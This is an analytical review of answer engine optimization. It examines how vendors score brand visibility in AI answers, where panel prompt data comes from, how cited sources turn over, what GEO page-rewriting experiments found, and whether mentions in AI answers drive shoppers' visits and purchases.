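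Martinez also shows how a brand with low visibility can get a high score. The chance that an engine cites a page is the product of three chances: that it searches, that it retrieves the page when it searches, and that it cites the page once retrieved. In Schulte and colleagues' quick repeats, 57.8 percent of ChatGPT's answers had no citations, which Martinez takes to mean that ChatGPT didn't search. Suppose an engine searches 42 percent of the time, retrieves Tessary's guide in a fifth of those searches, and cites the guide half the time after retrieving it. It would cite the guide in about 4 percent of all answers, but a dashboard that left out answers without citations would report 10 percent.

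Blank answers raise the same problem. *Who Owns the AI Recommendation?* (2026), which measured how often three AI systems named brands, excluded 136 empty answers from February 2026. All of them came from GPT-5.2 and made up about 11 percent of that model's answers. If a brand appeared in 60 percent of the model's answers, counting the empty ones, excluding them would raise its score to 67 percent. Martinez would count the empty answers, since a shopper who gets no answer sees no brand.

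The software also has to recognize a brand when it appears. Żatuchin's original method discarded most one-word names that appeared only once in the answers to a question, so it missed GoHighLevel, a real supplier of customer-management software. When he had an AI model recheck every candidate name, the list of brands changed for half of the 4,500 answers. He then had a different AI model read 600 answers twice. Its two lists matched for only 47 percent of the answers, though many disagreements were about whether to record a product under its own name or its parent company's. No human checked the results, so the study doesn't show which lists were right.

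Short names cause the opposite error. Schulte and colleagues searched for brand names as strings of letters in the text and warned that this could produce false matches. Their list of sports brands included On, a shoe company whose name occurs inside thousands of ordinary words. They may well have searched for a longer version of the name, but a tool that simply searched for those two letters could report a visibility rate near 100 percent, with a tiny margin of error.

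### Whose questions the prompts represent

The score also depends on which prompts the customer tracks. Suppose Tessary tracks two prompts. The first, which asks for the best carry-on, is used 90,000 times a month, and 2 percent of the answers name Tessary. The second, which asks for a suitcase with a ten-year warranty, is used 1,000 times a month, and half the answers name Tessary. The plain average of the two rates is 26 percent, but weighting them by how often people use each prompt gives 2.5 percent.

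Profound's customers choose which prompts to track, according to its *FAQ*, so a marketing team can raise its score by adding questions it already does well on. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* proposes a stricter procedure. A company lists its competitors before looking at any answers, measures them with prompts that name only the product category, and then adds prompts describing what its intended customers need.

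The exact wording of a prompt may matter less than it seems. In the SparkToro study, 142 people each wrote their own request for headphones for a relative who travels. Almost no two prompts were alike, with an average similarity in meaning of 0.081. Yet Search Engine Journal reports that Bose, Sony, Sennheiser and Apple each appeared in 55 to 77 percent of the 994 answers. When the purpose changed to gaming or podcasting, the answers named different brands. A company should therefore cover its customers' different needs before it worries about every phrasing. But the result comes from one market with a few famous brands, and the visibility of small brands may depend more on wording.

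Researchers have mostly had to guess what people ask AI assistants. Schulte and colleagues took prompts from the related questions in Google's search results, and Sielinski had ChatGPT write his. Profound's *About Prompt Volumes* argues that invented prompts often "reflect SEO assumptions", since people ask an AI assistant longer and more specific questions than they ask a search engine. Customers can search Prompt Volumes, Profound's database of real prompts, to see what people ask about and how often.

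The prompts come from consumer panels, groups of people who agree to let a company record what they do online. Profound licenses the data from other firms and says in its FAQ that it gets tens of millions of prompts a month from millions of people. *Marketers have a new audience to worry about* reports that Cadwallader wouldn't name the firms when Digiday asked.

Profound's figures for the size of its database are hard to reconcile. In 2025 Profound said it had more than 400 million conversations, "growing by 150M every month". Each conversation contains at least one prompt, so that rate is well above the tens of millions of prompts a month given in the May 2026 FAQ. Either the monthly supply shrank or Profound counts conversations and prompts differently. Profound's *Track what real users are asking* now advertises more than 1.5 billion conversations.

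On the same page, Profound promises "exact keyword volumes", but the volumes are estimates. Profound has to project from its panel to everyone who uses an answer engine, a step it calls panel projection. It doesn't publish its model, but the usual method is weighting. If people under 35 make up 60 percent of a panel and 40 percent of all users, each of their prompts counts as two thirds of a prompt, and each prompt from an older person counts as one and a half.

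Weighting can correct for characteristics that the company knows, such as age, income and country, but not for whatever makes some people willing to share their conversations. People who ask about illnesses or debts may be less likely to join, and many employers wouldn't allow tracking software on a work computer. The panel is therefore probably better evidence about suitcases than about health insurance or business software. According to Profound's FAQ, coverage is strongest in the United States, Britain and some European markets, and searches work best with two to four words. A customer can therefore estimate how often people discuss carry-ons, but usually not how often they ask a particular question.

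Profound describes the panels as double opt-in, which normally means that people agree to join and then confirm. It also says that it removes personal details, combines the data, and complies with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the California Consumer Privacy Act. In Briefly's *Your AI conversations are a new treasure trove for marketers*, a repost of an article about the company, a critic compares Profound with Onavo and Jumpshot, which collected people's online activity through apps that promised to protect them. A Profound spokesperson rejected the suggestion that the company used stolen data and said that all its data was "100 percent opt-in".

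Consent is a reasonable answer to the charge of theft, but panel members also tell AI assistants about relatives, colleagues and patients who never joined a panel. A conversation can also identify somebody without naming them, for instance by describing a rare illness in a small town, so combining prompts into totals reduces that risk more than deleting names does. Profound doesn't name its suppliers, so outsiders can't read what the panel members agreed to.

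### What the turnover of sources means for Profound's scores

Profound's best-known research result, as Lazarus reported it, is that up to 90 percent of cited pages may change over time. Profound's *AI Search Volatility* explains how the company measured such changes. It ran about 80,000 prompts per engine in mid-June 2025 and again in mid-July. For each prompt, it calculated the share of websites in the July answers that had been absent in June. This share was 40.5 percent for Perplexity, 53.4 percent for Microsoft Copilot, 54.1 percent for ChatGPT and 59.3 percent for Google's AI Overviews. Between January and July, it was 70 to 90 percent. The 90 percent figure is therefore the top of a range for a six-month gap, and it counts websites rather than pages.

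Profound calls this change "drift", but part of it would appear even if someone ran the same prompt twice in an afternoon. The similarity scores from the academic studies give a rough idea of how much when converted into shares of sources replaced, using the formula for lists of equal length.

| Engine | Profound, one month apart | Sielinski, within nine days | Schulte and colleagues, within one day |
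|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT or SearchGPT | 54% | 43–50% | 62% |
| Perplexity | 41% | 33% | 56% |

The studies used different prompts and methods, and Profound may have pooled several days' answers, which would hide some of the randomness. Even so, most of what Profound measured over a month could be due to chance. The company could settle this by publishing the same figure for prompts repeated within a few days.

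Chance can't explain all the turnover, because it would produce the same turnover after six months as after one. Turnover rises from 40–60 percent after one month to 70–90 percent after six, or about 6 points a month, and Profound describes the increase as roughly linear. Extending that line back to zero months gives 34 to 54 percent, close to the turnover in Sielinski's repeats. On this reading, a third to a half of the sources change from one answer to the next by chance, and lasting change accounts for the monthly increase.

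Other companies' figures also suggest that many sources disappear and come back. SISTRIX's *AI Citation drift*, which covers 82,619 prompts over 17 weeks, found that ChatGPT replaced 74 percent of its sources every week. If those replacements were permanent, less than 1 percent of the original sources would remain after four weeks. But Profound found that nearly half of the websites in July's ChatGPT answers had also appeared a month earlier.

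BrightEdge's *AI Search Citations* reports that 96.8 percent of cited websites saw no change in their share of citations from one week to the next. SISTRIX and Profound found more change, but they measured which websites appeared. BrightEdge's *AI Search Engine Citation Volatility* found that rarely cited websites were 70 times as volatile as frequently cited ones, so a few prominent websites can keep a steady share of citations while hundreds of minor ones appear and disappear.

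When 90 percent of an engine's sources change, a brand's visibility may change less, because the engine can replace one review that praises Halden with another. Schulte and colleagues found that brands carried over from day to day more often than sources did.

Profound's argument that its result supports continuous monitoring is partly right. Random variation is a reason to average many answers, as Profound advises, and slow drift is a reason to repeat the measurement, but neither requires a marketer to check the results every day. Randomness also makes explanations of short-term changes less reliable, including those from Profound's Aim feature. When a third or more of the sources change by chance, Aim will nearly always find a newly cited page to explain a rise of a few points.

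## Whether changing web content makes AI answers name a brand more

Much of the advice sold to companies that want to raise their visibility rate goes back to a 2023 experiment, in which rewriting a web page increased its share of an AI answer by "up to 40%". Later experiments found smaller gains, no gains or even losses. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments tested different steps between a web page and an answer.

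### The experiment behind "up to 40 percent"

*GEO*, a paper by Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, gave generative engine optimization its name. It appeared online in November 2023 and at a conference the following August. The researchers collected 10,000 queries, including real Bing and Google searches, Oxford essay questions and Reddit users' requests for simple explanations. For each query, they saved the text of the top five Google results. They tested their rewriting methods on 1,000 of the queries.

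GPT-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, received the five pages for a query and wrote five answers with citations. The researchers then picked one of the pages at random, had the model rewrite it, and generated the answers again. They tried nine kinds of rewriting. Some added quotations, statistics, references or, in keyword stuffing, words from the query. Others changed only the style, for example by making the text simpler, more fluent or more authoritative.

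Their main measure, position-adjusted word count, estimates how much of an answer draws on each page. It counts the words in every sentence that cites the page, splitting them equally if the sentence cites several pages. Later sentences get less weight, with the word count of sentence k in an answer of N sentences multiplied by e^(−k/N). The researchers then scaled the five pages' scores to add up to 100 percent.

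Suppose an answer has four sentences of 20 words, each citing a different page. The sentences have weights of 0.78, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.37, in order. The page cited in the first sentence gets 35 percent of the total and the page cited in the last gets 17 percent, although both support the same number of words. The researchers based the lower weights for later sentences on how people click on search results, and didn't test whether people read AI answers the same way.

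Adding quotations raised the rewritten page's average share from 19.3 to 27.2 percent. This gain of 7.9 percentage points is 41 percent of the original share, which is the source of the "up to 40%" figure. Adding statistics raised the share to 25.2 percent, while keyword stuffing lowered it to 17.7 percent. The team also had GPT-3.5 judge each page's prominence on seven aspects, such as its influence on the answer and the chance that a reader would click the link. Quotations raised that score by 28 percent.

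The 40 percent increase is in words linked to a page, whether or not they name a brand, not in the number of answers that cite the page or people who click on it. If Tessary, the invented luggage maker, added quotations to its size guide, the answer might contain more words about cabin limits and still recommend Halden. The result also doesn't show that quotations help an engine find a page, because the model received the page every time.

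Some of the gain may also have come from false statistics and references, which an honest company could not publish. Martinez points out that the experiment had no strong check on whether the added statistics and references were true. One of the paper's examples adds an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement in the last decade" to an article about robots, and the article's visibility rises by 65.5 percent.

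In a separate test, Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote all five pages at once. When they added references to every page, the share of the answer drawn from the page Google ranked fifth rose 115.1 percent on average, while the first-ranked page's share fell 30.3 percent. They concluded that GEO could help small businesses compete with large ones. But percentage gains look large when the starting share is small. If the fifth-ranked page began with 6 percent of the answer, it would end with about 13 percent. A page that ranks fifth on Google also already outranks nearly every other page on the web, so the result provides little evidence about a small business on the third page of results.

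The team also tried 200 queries on a real product, Perplexity. They couldn't choose which web pages it would use, so they uploaded the text as files instead of using its web search. Adding quotations raised the page's word share from 24.1 to 29.1 percent, a gain of about a fifth. Adding references raised the word share to 26.8 percent but lowered the AI judge's score from 24.7 to 19.0.

### The same methods on newer models

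The gains from the 2023 methods look much smaller on newer models. *Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the bank Capital One, ran all nine methods again on the same kind of test, using two models whose weights are public. Its rewriting instructions and position discount were slightly different from the originals, so the models may not account for the whole change.

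| Change to the page | GPT-3.5, 2023 | gpt-oss-120b, 2026 | Llama 3.3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | +41% | +10% | +12% |
| Add statistics | +31% | +15% | +11% |
| Improve fluency | +28% | +9% | +6% |
| Add references | +27% | +8% | +6% |
| Add technical terms | +18% | +7% | −3% |
| Simplify the language | +14% | +10% | +6% |
| Sound more authoritative | +10% | +5% | +4% |
| Use unusual words | +6% | +1% | −3% |
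| Add words from the query | −8% | +2% | +7% |

*Relative change in the page's position-adjusted share of the answer.*

Keyword stuffing, the one method that had lowered a page's share in 2023, now slightly raised it. Shortening the text, which the earlier study hadn't tried, raised the share by 17 percent on gpt-oss-120b but only 4 percent on Llama, so a company can't assume that a method tested on one model will work as well on another.

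Sourirajan and colleagues did much better with their own system, which picks a combination from 15 possible changes for each page. It raised the page's share by 63 percent on gpt-oss-120b and 46 percent on Llama. But the system reads the query and the competing pages before it chooses. Tessary has to publish one size guide for all shoppers, without knowing what they will type or which other pages the engine will retrieve.

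In *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization*, Ramakrishna and Andreopoulos (2026) tried to revise web pages without using a query. Their software extracts the things a page mentions and the relationships between them, then looks these up in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. It searches for closely related facts that the page leaves out, giving priority to those linked to several parts of the page. A language model then adds a short clause or sentence about each one. For example, a page about carry-on suitcases that discusses airlines and batteries might gain a sentence on the rules for lithium batteries in cabin luggage.

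The share of queries for which the answer cited the page rose from 65.7 to 72.6 percent, and the page's position-adjusted word count rose by 12.6 percent. Individual pages gained less reliably. When the researchers worded each question five ways, 66 percent of the pages gained on average, but only 22.2 percent did at least as well as before on all five wordings. The researchers compared the new pages only with the originals, not with pages given the same amount of other relevant text, so it is unclear whether the method finds especially useful facts or whether longer pages give a model more to cite.

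### Moving up the order of recommendations

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how early an answer cited a page, because a page can take up more of an answer without moving ahead of its competitors. It used more than 1,900 queries in six areas: retail products, video games, books, general web questions, news and debates. In the product tests, a model typically received ten descriptions and had to recommend the best five in order, which is close to what a brand cares about.

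The study tested most of the 2023 methods and added two. One combined several kinds of rewriting, and the other put a structured summary at the top of the page. Only three of the 54 combinations of method and subject produced a statistically significant improvement on GPT-4o-mini. The summary moved retail products up by 0.36 places and video games by 0.24, and the combined rewrite moved retail products up by 0.18. No method worked reliably for questions outside shopping. On Claude 3.5 Haiku, no method produced a significant gain, and all of them pushed retail products down.

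The average change can be small even when individual answers change more. With the summary, 26.2 percent of retail products moved up, 12.8 percent moved down and 61.0 percent did not move. A seller who saw one product rise could easily think the method works much better than it does.

The order in which the model received the pages mattered far more. Putting a retail product first in the list moved it up 2.77 places in the answer. This shows that a high rank would be valuable, and Puerto and colleagues take it as evidence for traditional SEO. But they moved the product to the top themselves, and a real SEO team might work for months without getting it there.

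Both sets of results can be right. Suppose an answer recommends Halden and then Tessary, with one sentence each. If a new quotation leads to an extra sentence about Tessary, its share of the answer rises but it is still second. Allowing for position hardly changed the result for quotations in the 2023 paper, where they raised the plain word count by 43 percent and the position-adjusted count by 41. It therefore seems strained to read the adjusted figures as an early sign of weak effects on order, as Puerto and colleagues suggest. The newer models and different tasks probably also explain some of the gap.

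### When the engine has to find the page first

All these experiments hand the page to the model. On the web, a rewrite can also change the chance that an engine finds it.

Suppose an engine retrieves Tessary's page for 20 percent of relevant prompts and cites it 30 percent of those times. The page is then cited in 6 percent of answers (0.20 × 0.30). A rewrite that raises the citation rate after retrieval to 42 percent, a relative gain of 40 percent, brings that share to 8.4 percent. But if the new wording also cuts the retrieval rate to 14 percent, the share falls to 5.9 percent, slightly below where it started. An experiment that begins after retrieval would show the same 40 percent gain in both cases.

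*SAGEO Arena* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measures each step with an answer engine built for the study, which holds 171,003 web pages and answers 2,700 queries. A keyword search finds candidate passages, a model reranks them, and GPT-5-mini writes an answer from the top ten. For each query, the researchers randomly chose a page that had reached the top ten, rewrote it without using the query, put it back in the index and ran the search again. They tried ten rewriting methods, eight of them from the 2023 paper.

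| Part of the page rewritten | In the top 20 after search | In the top 10 after reranking | Cited in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Main text | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Title, description, headings and markup | 71% | 83% | 52% |
| Both | 67% | 75% | 48% |
| Both, with a method designed for each step | 75% | 80% | 58% |

*The three middle rows are averages over ten methods.*

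Rewriting the main text lowered the page's chances at every step, partly because it removed words that people typed. One rewrite, for example, replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines". Better titles and descriptions helped the search program because they added specific names, as when "Panel Clarifies Advice" became "IOM Panel Clarifies Vitamin D Guidance".

The method in the last row puts important names and numbers in the title and description, opens the body text with the main claim, and replaces vague pronouns with the names they refer to. It raised the citation rate from 50 to 58 percent, even though a fifth of the pages dropped out of the top ten after reranking. The result is encouraging for AEO because the test allowed for the page failing to reach the model.

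The losses in the table may be larger than most websites would see. Every page began in the top ten, so the reranking figure could only fall, and the test left out pages in eleventh place that a rewrite might have lifted. The search program also matched exact words. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with one that compares meanings, rewriting the main text reduced the page's chance of reaching the top 20 by about 2 percent instead of 9 percent.

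Results for AutoGEO, a system that learns what answer engines tend to favour and rewrites pages accordingly, vary greatly with the test. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025), the paper that introduced AutoGEO, reports that it consistently beat earlier methods. In the Capital One experiment, it raised a page's share by 36 percent on gpt-oss-120b. But in Kim and colleagues' full engine, using it on the main text cut citations by 22 percent. It tended to make pages much longer, which diluted the words the search program was looking for.

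Shopping had the worst results of the nine subject areas and was the only one where every method lowered the citation rate. The researchers think product pages already suit their customers, and that a more formal rewrite fits poorly with casual requests such as "gift ideas for my friend". This is a warning for retailers, who are among the most likely buyers of AEO software.

### Evidence from live answer engines

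Researchers can't control what commercial engines retrieve, so most studies of these engines compare existing pages instead of rewriting some. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity 651 questions about American home internet service every day for 90 days. They collected 143,249 answers and examined the pages those answers cited.

Pages that followed several popular recommendations had more citations when the researchers compared pages across different websites, but none of these differences remained statistically significant when they compared pages within the same website. Across websites, pages with a block of frequently asked questions (FAQs) had 18.1 percent more citations, and pages with a summary box had 20.9 percent more. Pages with author details, structured markup for search engines or faster loading also had more. Within the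 same website, pages with FAQ blocks had 3.4 percent fewer citations than the others.

The reason is that the most-cited websites also use these features more. FAQ blocks appeared on 43 percent of pages from the most-cited quarter of websites and 23 percent of pages from the least-cited quarter. For example, a large internet provider may put FAQs on every page but get cited because it is well known. A consultant who compared its pages with a small provider's would wrongly attribute the citations to the FAQs.

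Within a website, pages that more closely matched the questions people ask had more citations. Chen and Koudas scored each page by how close its best-matching paragraph was in meaning to any of the 651 questions. A page that scored one standard deviation above average, higher than about five pages in six, had 15.5 percent more citations. This pattern held on all three engines. Pages whose titles matched a question also had more citations on Gemini and Perplexity, but not on ChatGPT, which rewrites the question before it searches.

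The evidence is weaker for the pages that a brand can edit most easily. On internet providers' websites, no page feature passed all five required statistical tests, perhaps because these companies build their pages from shared templates. Matching did separate the providers' cited pages from pages that no engine cited, but many of the uncited pages probably covered topics unrelated to any of the 651 questions.

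To observe the search step, the researchers sent the questions through the engines' developer interfaces and recorded the results. ChatGPT cited only pages that its own search had retrieved. Differences in retrieval accounted for 32 percent of the variation in citations between pages of the same website, while all measured page features combined accounted for 2.8 percent. The pages ChatGPT retrieved rarely matched Google's or Bing's results. So ChatGPT depends on a search ranking, as SEO specialists argue, but a page's rank on Google is a poor predictor of that ranking.

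A successful rewrite may not last. Consecutive two-week periods shared 40 percent of the variation in ChatGPT citations between pages of one website, while two-week periods ten weeks apart shared only 14 percent. The study used small models, such as GPT-5.4 nano, so results may differ in the main ChatGPT product.

Editing a website also can't change mentions that come from a model's training. In 46 percent of the cases where ChatGPT named a provider, no page supported the mention. When Chen and Koudas gave models products with identical facts, changing only the brand names changed the ranking. A famous company therefore has an advantage that Tessary can't remove by rewriting its size guide. In a second market, of small business-software companies, the models had little information about the brands from training, and a company held a steady position only if the search found evidence about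 it. Publishing useful pages may matter more to small brands than to large ones.

Tannenbaum tried to separate a brand's history from what happens in a particular answer. His fitted stage model predicts whether GPT or Gemini will name a brand, using this equation:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α + β ln(h/(1 − h)) + γE + δF + controls for the kind of question

Here p is the chance of a mention and p/(1 − p) is the odds. The brand's history, h, is its number of earlier mentions plus 0.1, divided by the number of earlier runs plus 2, so three mentions in eight runs give 31 percent. E is 1 if the engine cites the brand's own website, and F is 1 if the engine put the brand's name into one of its own searches; otherwise each is 0. The Greek letters are weights that he estimated separately for each engine.

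On GPT, the odds of a mention were 14.7 times as high when the answer cited the brand's own website, enough to raise a 5 percent chance to about 44 percent. When he compared repeated runs of the same prompt, mention rates were 40.2 percentage points higher on GPT and 49.0 points higher on Gemini in the runs that cited the brand's website, so the difference doesn't just reflect famous brands or easy questions.

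A brand shouldn't expect that gain from a rewrite, because the engine selects its citations while it is answering, and something else, such as a new review, could cause both the citation and the mention. Most of the model's accuracy also came from history. Given one GPT answer that named the brand and one that didn't, the model ranked the first higher 96.3 percent of the time, compared with 93.7 percent using history alone. A brand that appeared in recent answers will probably appear in the next one, regardless of that week's marketing.

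Few studies have changed pages on a live website. Martinez describes one by Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), who looked at visits from ChatGPT to a site that had applied AEO to some of its pages. Total visits grew 5.7-fold, but visits to the unchanged pages also grew 3.5-fold as ChatGPT became more popular. After allowing for that growth, the researchers estimated that the changes multiplied visits by 1.82, with a plausible range of 1.31 to 2.54. A stricter check, which tests whether similar jumps appear at other times, gave a p-value of 0.16, too high to rule out chance. Zhang and colleagues (2026), an industry team, reported 20 percent more traffic than a control group after a large rollout, but gave too little detail for others to judge the result.

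### Why gains shrink when competitors do the same

An answer has limited space, so a method that works for one company loses value as others copy it. Suppose five pages would each get 20 percent of an answer, and a good rewrite multiplies a page's weight by 1.5. If only one company rewrites its page, the total weight rises from 5 to 5.5 and that page gets 1.5/5.5, or 27.3 percent.

| Number of pages that change | Share for each changed page | Share for each unchanged page |
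|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 20.0% |
| 1 | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| 3 | 23.1% | 15.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 14.3% |
| 5 | 20.0% | n/a |

Once all five companies have changed their content, each is back at 20 percent and has paid for the work. Yet no company would want to be the only one that refused, because its share would fall to 14.3 percent. AEO companies could therefore keep selling a service that leaves their customers, as a group, no more visible than before.

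Puerto and colleagues found this pattern when they tested their two best methods on retail products and video games. As the number of products using the same method rose from one in ten to all ten, the average gain fell steadily and approached zero. Sourirajan and colleagues let up to four of a page's competitors use a mixture of rewriting methods. Their own system, which takes competitors' pages into account, also became less effective, but more slowly than the alternatives.

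Part of this follows from how the measures are defined. Shares of an answer must add up to 100 percent, and one product can't move up a ranking unless another moves down. The visibility rate has no such limit, because an engine could name four suitcases instead of three. Shoppers may benefit from competition that leaves no brand ahead. If all five companies add accurate weights and warranty terms to their pages, the answer should improve even though no company's share rises.

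### What researchers and vendors recommend

Martinez's survey of 45 studies, covering work up to July 2026, finds strong evidence that changing a page can change an AI engine's answer once the engine has retrieved the page. There is much weaker evidence that the same changes help an engine find the page or bring it more visitors. No technique in the survey had a lasting effect on retrieval or visits across several engines.

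The survey also rates individual methods. A page's relevance and its position among the retrieved pages rank highest. Verifiable figures, clear definitions and comparisons have moderate support, as do recent dates and prices when the question calls for them. Simpler or more fluent writing has weaker support, an authoritative tone has little, and keyword stuffing has no effect or does harm. In one experiment behind these ratings, Vishwakarma and colleagues (2026) ran 252,000 trials on six models. They found that stating a price or a recent date helped a page get cited first, while changes in formatting alone had weak effects.

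Martinez therefore recommends making a page relevant, complete, verifiable and readable by search software, as a careful web editor would have tried to do before ChatGPT existed. Martinez also recommends measuring separately whether engines retrieve the page, cite it and report it accurately.

AEO vendors offer more specific advice. Kumar says the writing software at his company, Ranqo, aims for an opening that names its subject, quotable statistics and claims, an FAQ block and structured headings. He relies mainly on the 2023 experiment to justify these features, although his paper also cites Puerto and colleagues' finding that most such tactics don't help. Newer evidence supports some of the features better than others.

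| Ranqo's advice | What later studies found |
|---|---|
| Name the subject in the opening | Kim and colleagues found in case studies that pages with an early, direct answer ranked higher. |
| Add quotable statistics | They raised a page's share of the answer by 11 to 15 percent in Sourirajan and colleagues' test, but moved pages down for web and debate questions in Puerto and colleagues'. |
| Include an FAQ block | Chen and Koudas found no significant effect within a website. |
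| Use structured headings | Chen and Koudas found no effect, but headings were among the fields that improved retrieval in Kim and colleagues' word-matching search. |

Kumar doesn't claim to have shown that Ranqo's articles increase citations, and leaves that question to a future randomized trial. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) outlines how such a trial could work. Researchers would test five versions of pages from several industries: the original, one with better headings, one with added evidence, one that matches the question more closely, and one with all the changes. They would send the same prompts to each engine during the same period and compare the citations.

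AEO companies are well placed to run such a trial. Profound's software already publishes pages for customers and submits their prompts every day. Profound could publish a random half of a customer's planned changes this month, hold the rest until next month, and compare how often answers name the brand on the prompts each half targets.

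## Whether being named in AI answers brings customers

Even if Profound's customers can get their names into more answers, they benefit only if more people buy from them. Tessary, the invented luggage maker, needs a shopper to read an answer, notice its name, and click a link or remember the name. The shopper must then find the suitcase at a website or shop and choose it over the others there. People drop out at every step, and Tessary can observe very little before they visit its website.

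### Why most of these visits don't look like AI visits

When someone clicks a link, the browser usually sends the new website the address of the site they came from, called the referrer. Analytics software uses the referrer to sort visits by source and counts a visit through a link in an AI answer as an AI referral. Companies commonly credit a sale to whichever source last brought the buyer to the website, a method called last-click attribution.

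A shopper who reads about Tessary in ChatGPT and then types "Tessary carry-on" into Google therefore counts as a customer from search. If the shopper types Tessary's web address, the software records a direct visit. If the shopper buys the suitcase in a department store, Tessary's website has no record of the sale.

People rarely click through from ChatGPT to other websites. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) studied desktop browsing by American households from October 2024 to July 2025. People followed a link to an outside website in 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions, compared with 31.1 percent of Google searches, partly because many people use ChatGPT for tasks that need no website, such as drafting a letter. People who were mostly browsing brands' online shops at the time followed a link in 9.5 percent of ChatGPT sessions.

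In *Straight to the Product*, Iannelli and Ai (2026) used a consumer panel that records both AI conversations and browsing to study visits to twenty large online retailers between February and October 2026. Of the visits made to a retailer in the day after an AI assistant recommended it or one of its products, 11% came through the assistant's link and 54% followed a web search. Most of the rest were direct visits or came from reopened tabs or links on other websites.

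Some of these people would have visited the retailer anyway. When Iannelli and Ai subtracted the same people's usual visits, the link accounted for 19 percent of the extra visits. A retailer can therefore roughly estimate how many visits AI answers bring by multiplying its AI referrals by about five, not nine.

### How many people shop with answer engines

More than half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose products, according to *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026). EMARKETER's *Cyber Week will show how well retailers have adopted AI* (2026) cites a survey by the company Impact in which 69 percent of American consumers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping. The most popular uses were finding deals, comparing prices and summarizing promotions. Those uses don't necessarily help a lesser-known brand, since a shopper who asks where a Halden suitcase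 is cheapest may never hear of Tessary.

Manic reports that AI agents placed about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders, so the automated buying that Lightspeed and Cadwallader expect is still rare.

In mid-2025, chatbots accounted for just over 5 percent of desktop search traffic in the United States. Shi and colleagues note that by November 2026, OpenAI was reporting that ChatGPT alone handled a fifth as many searches as Google. OpenAI counted only requests that made ChatGPT search the web. The two figures measure different things, so we can't calculate a growth rate from them, but there is little doubt that searching with chatbots has become more common.

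In *ChatGPT Referrals to E-Commerce Websites*, Kaiser and Schulze (2026) analysed visits to 973 online shops from August 2024 to July 2025. At the end of that period, ChatGPT brought less than 0.2 percent of visits, and Google's unpaid search results brought about 200 times as many.

More recent figures from Adobe give the growth in AI referrals but not their share of all visits. *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026), which draws on more than a trillion visits to American retail websites, reports that AI referrals on Cyber Monday rose 91 percent from 2025 to 2026. Adobe (2026) had reported a 670 percent rise for the year before, but the number of visits added was about the same in both years. If there were 100 AI referrals on Cyber Monday in 2024, there were 770 in 2025 and about 1,470 in 2026. Even if AI's share of all visits has grown fivefold since Kaiser and Schulze's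 study, it is still no more than 1 percent.

### How visitors from AI answers buy

People who arrive from an AI link used to buy less often than other visitors but now buy more often. Chain Store Age and Sugue (2026), in *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites*, reported Adobe's figures for March and September, and Adobe itself published the Cyber Monday figures.

| Date | Purchase rate of AI visitors, compared with other visitors |
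|---|---|
| March 2025 | 38% lower |
| Cyber Monday 2025 | 17% higher |
| March 2026 | 42% higher |
| September 2026 | 90% higher |
| Cyber Monday 2026 | 72% higher |

On Cyber Monday 2026, AI visitors also brought in 103 percent more revenue per visit. Adobe sells marketing software and benefits when retailers focus on these visitors, but an independent dataset supports its starting point. Kaiser and Schulze's totals for February to early August 2025 imply that 1.07 percent of visits from ChatGPT ended in a purchase, 31 percent below the 1.54 percent rate for all visits.

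Much of that gap came from differences between websites, devices and months. After adjusting for these, Kaiser and Schulze found that, compared with visitors from ChatGPT, visitors from unpaid search were 13 percent more likely to buy and visitors from paid social media posts were 53 percent less likely. The gap with search was no longer statistically significant in several of their checks. For complex products and services, such as vehicles and finance, ChatGPT's visitors bought more often than search visitors. That fits Cadwallader's view that people rely on AI most for purchases that take research.

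Adobe's newer figures compare AI visitors with all other visitors, including those from email and social media, so they don't show how AI visitors compare with search visitors alone.

A high purchase rate also doesn't mean that AI answers create sales. Suppose 1,000 people visit Tessary's website and 20 of them buy a suitcase, a rate of 2 percent. The next year, the same 1,000 people ask ChatGPT first. Eight hundred learn from its answers that Tessary's suitcase is too big for their airline, so they never visit the site. The other 200 click through, and the same 20 people buy. The purchase rate rises to 10 percent, but Tessary still sells only 20 suitcases.

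An AI referral may also replace a visit that would have come from Google. Shi and colleagues estimate that households that had previously searched little cut their use of Google, Bing and Yahoo by 36 percent when ChatGPT's web search became available to people without an account in February 2025. They found no detectable change for households overall.

### Whether a recommendation sends people to a brand

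The best evidence that mentions affect shoppers comes from the same panel. *From Prompt to Purchase* (Iannelli and Ai, 2026) studied people who had shown no sign of interest in a brand in the week before an AI assistant named it. It compared what they did in the seven days after the answer with what they had done two, three and four weeks before it.

| Action within seven days | Usual rate | Rate after a recommendation | Rise after a neutral mention |
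|---|---|---|---|
| Searched Google for the brand | 2.9% | 7.2% | 1.8 points |
| Visited the brand's website | 3.1% | 5.5% | 1.1 points |
| Viewed the brand's products at a retailer | 0.8% | 1.8% | 0.3 points |

People who ask about suitcases may already be about to shop for one, so the researchers also checked competing brands that the same answers had left out. Searches for those brands rose by only 0.6 points. A brand's place in the answer made little difference to later searches, which is some support for counting every mention equally, as a visibility rate does. But a recommendation had more than twice the effect of a neutral mention, and the rate doesn't reflect that difference.

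The results were misleading when Iannelli and Ai included people who already knew the brand. Visits to a brand's website were already rising in the three days before the answer, because many answers name something the person already uses. A company that credits AI with every visit after a mention will be crediting it with many visits from existing customers.

In their later study, when an answer named a specific product at a store, 2.07 percent of shoppers who hadn't visited that store in the past week opened the product's page within a day, up from 0.02 percent in earlier weeks. If 3 percent of those visits led to a purchase (an invented but plausible rate), 10,000 such answers would lead to about six sales within a day.

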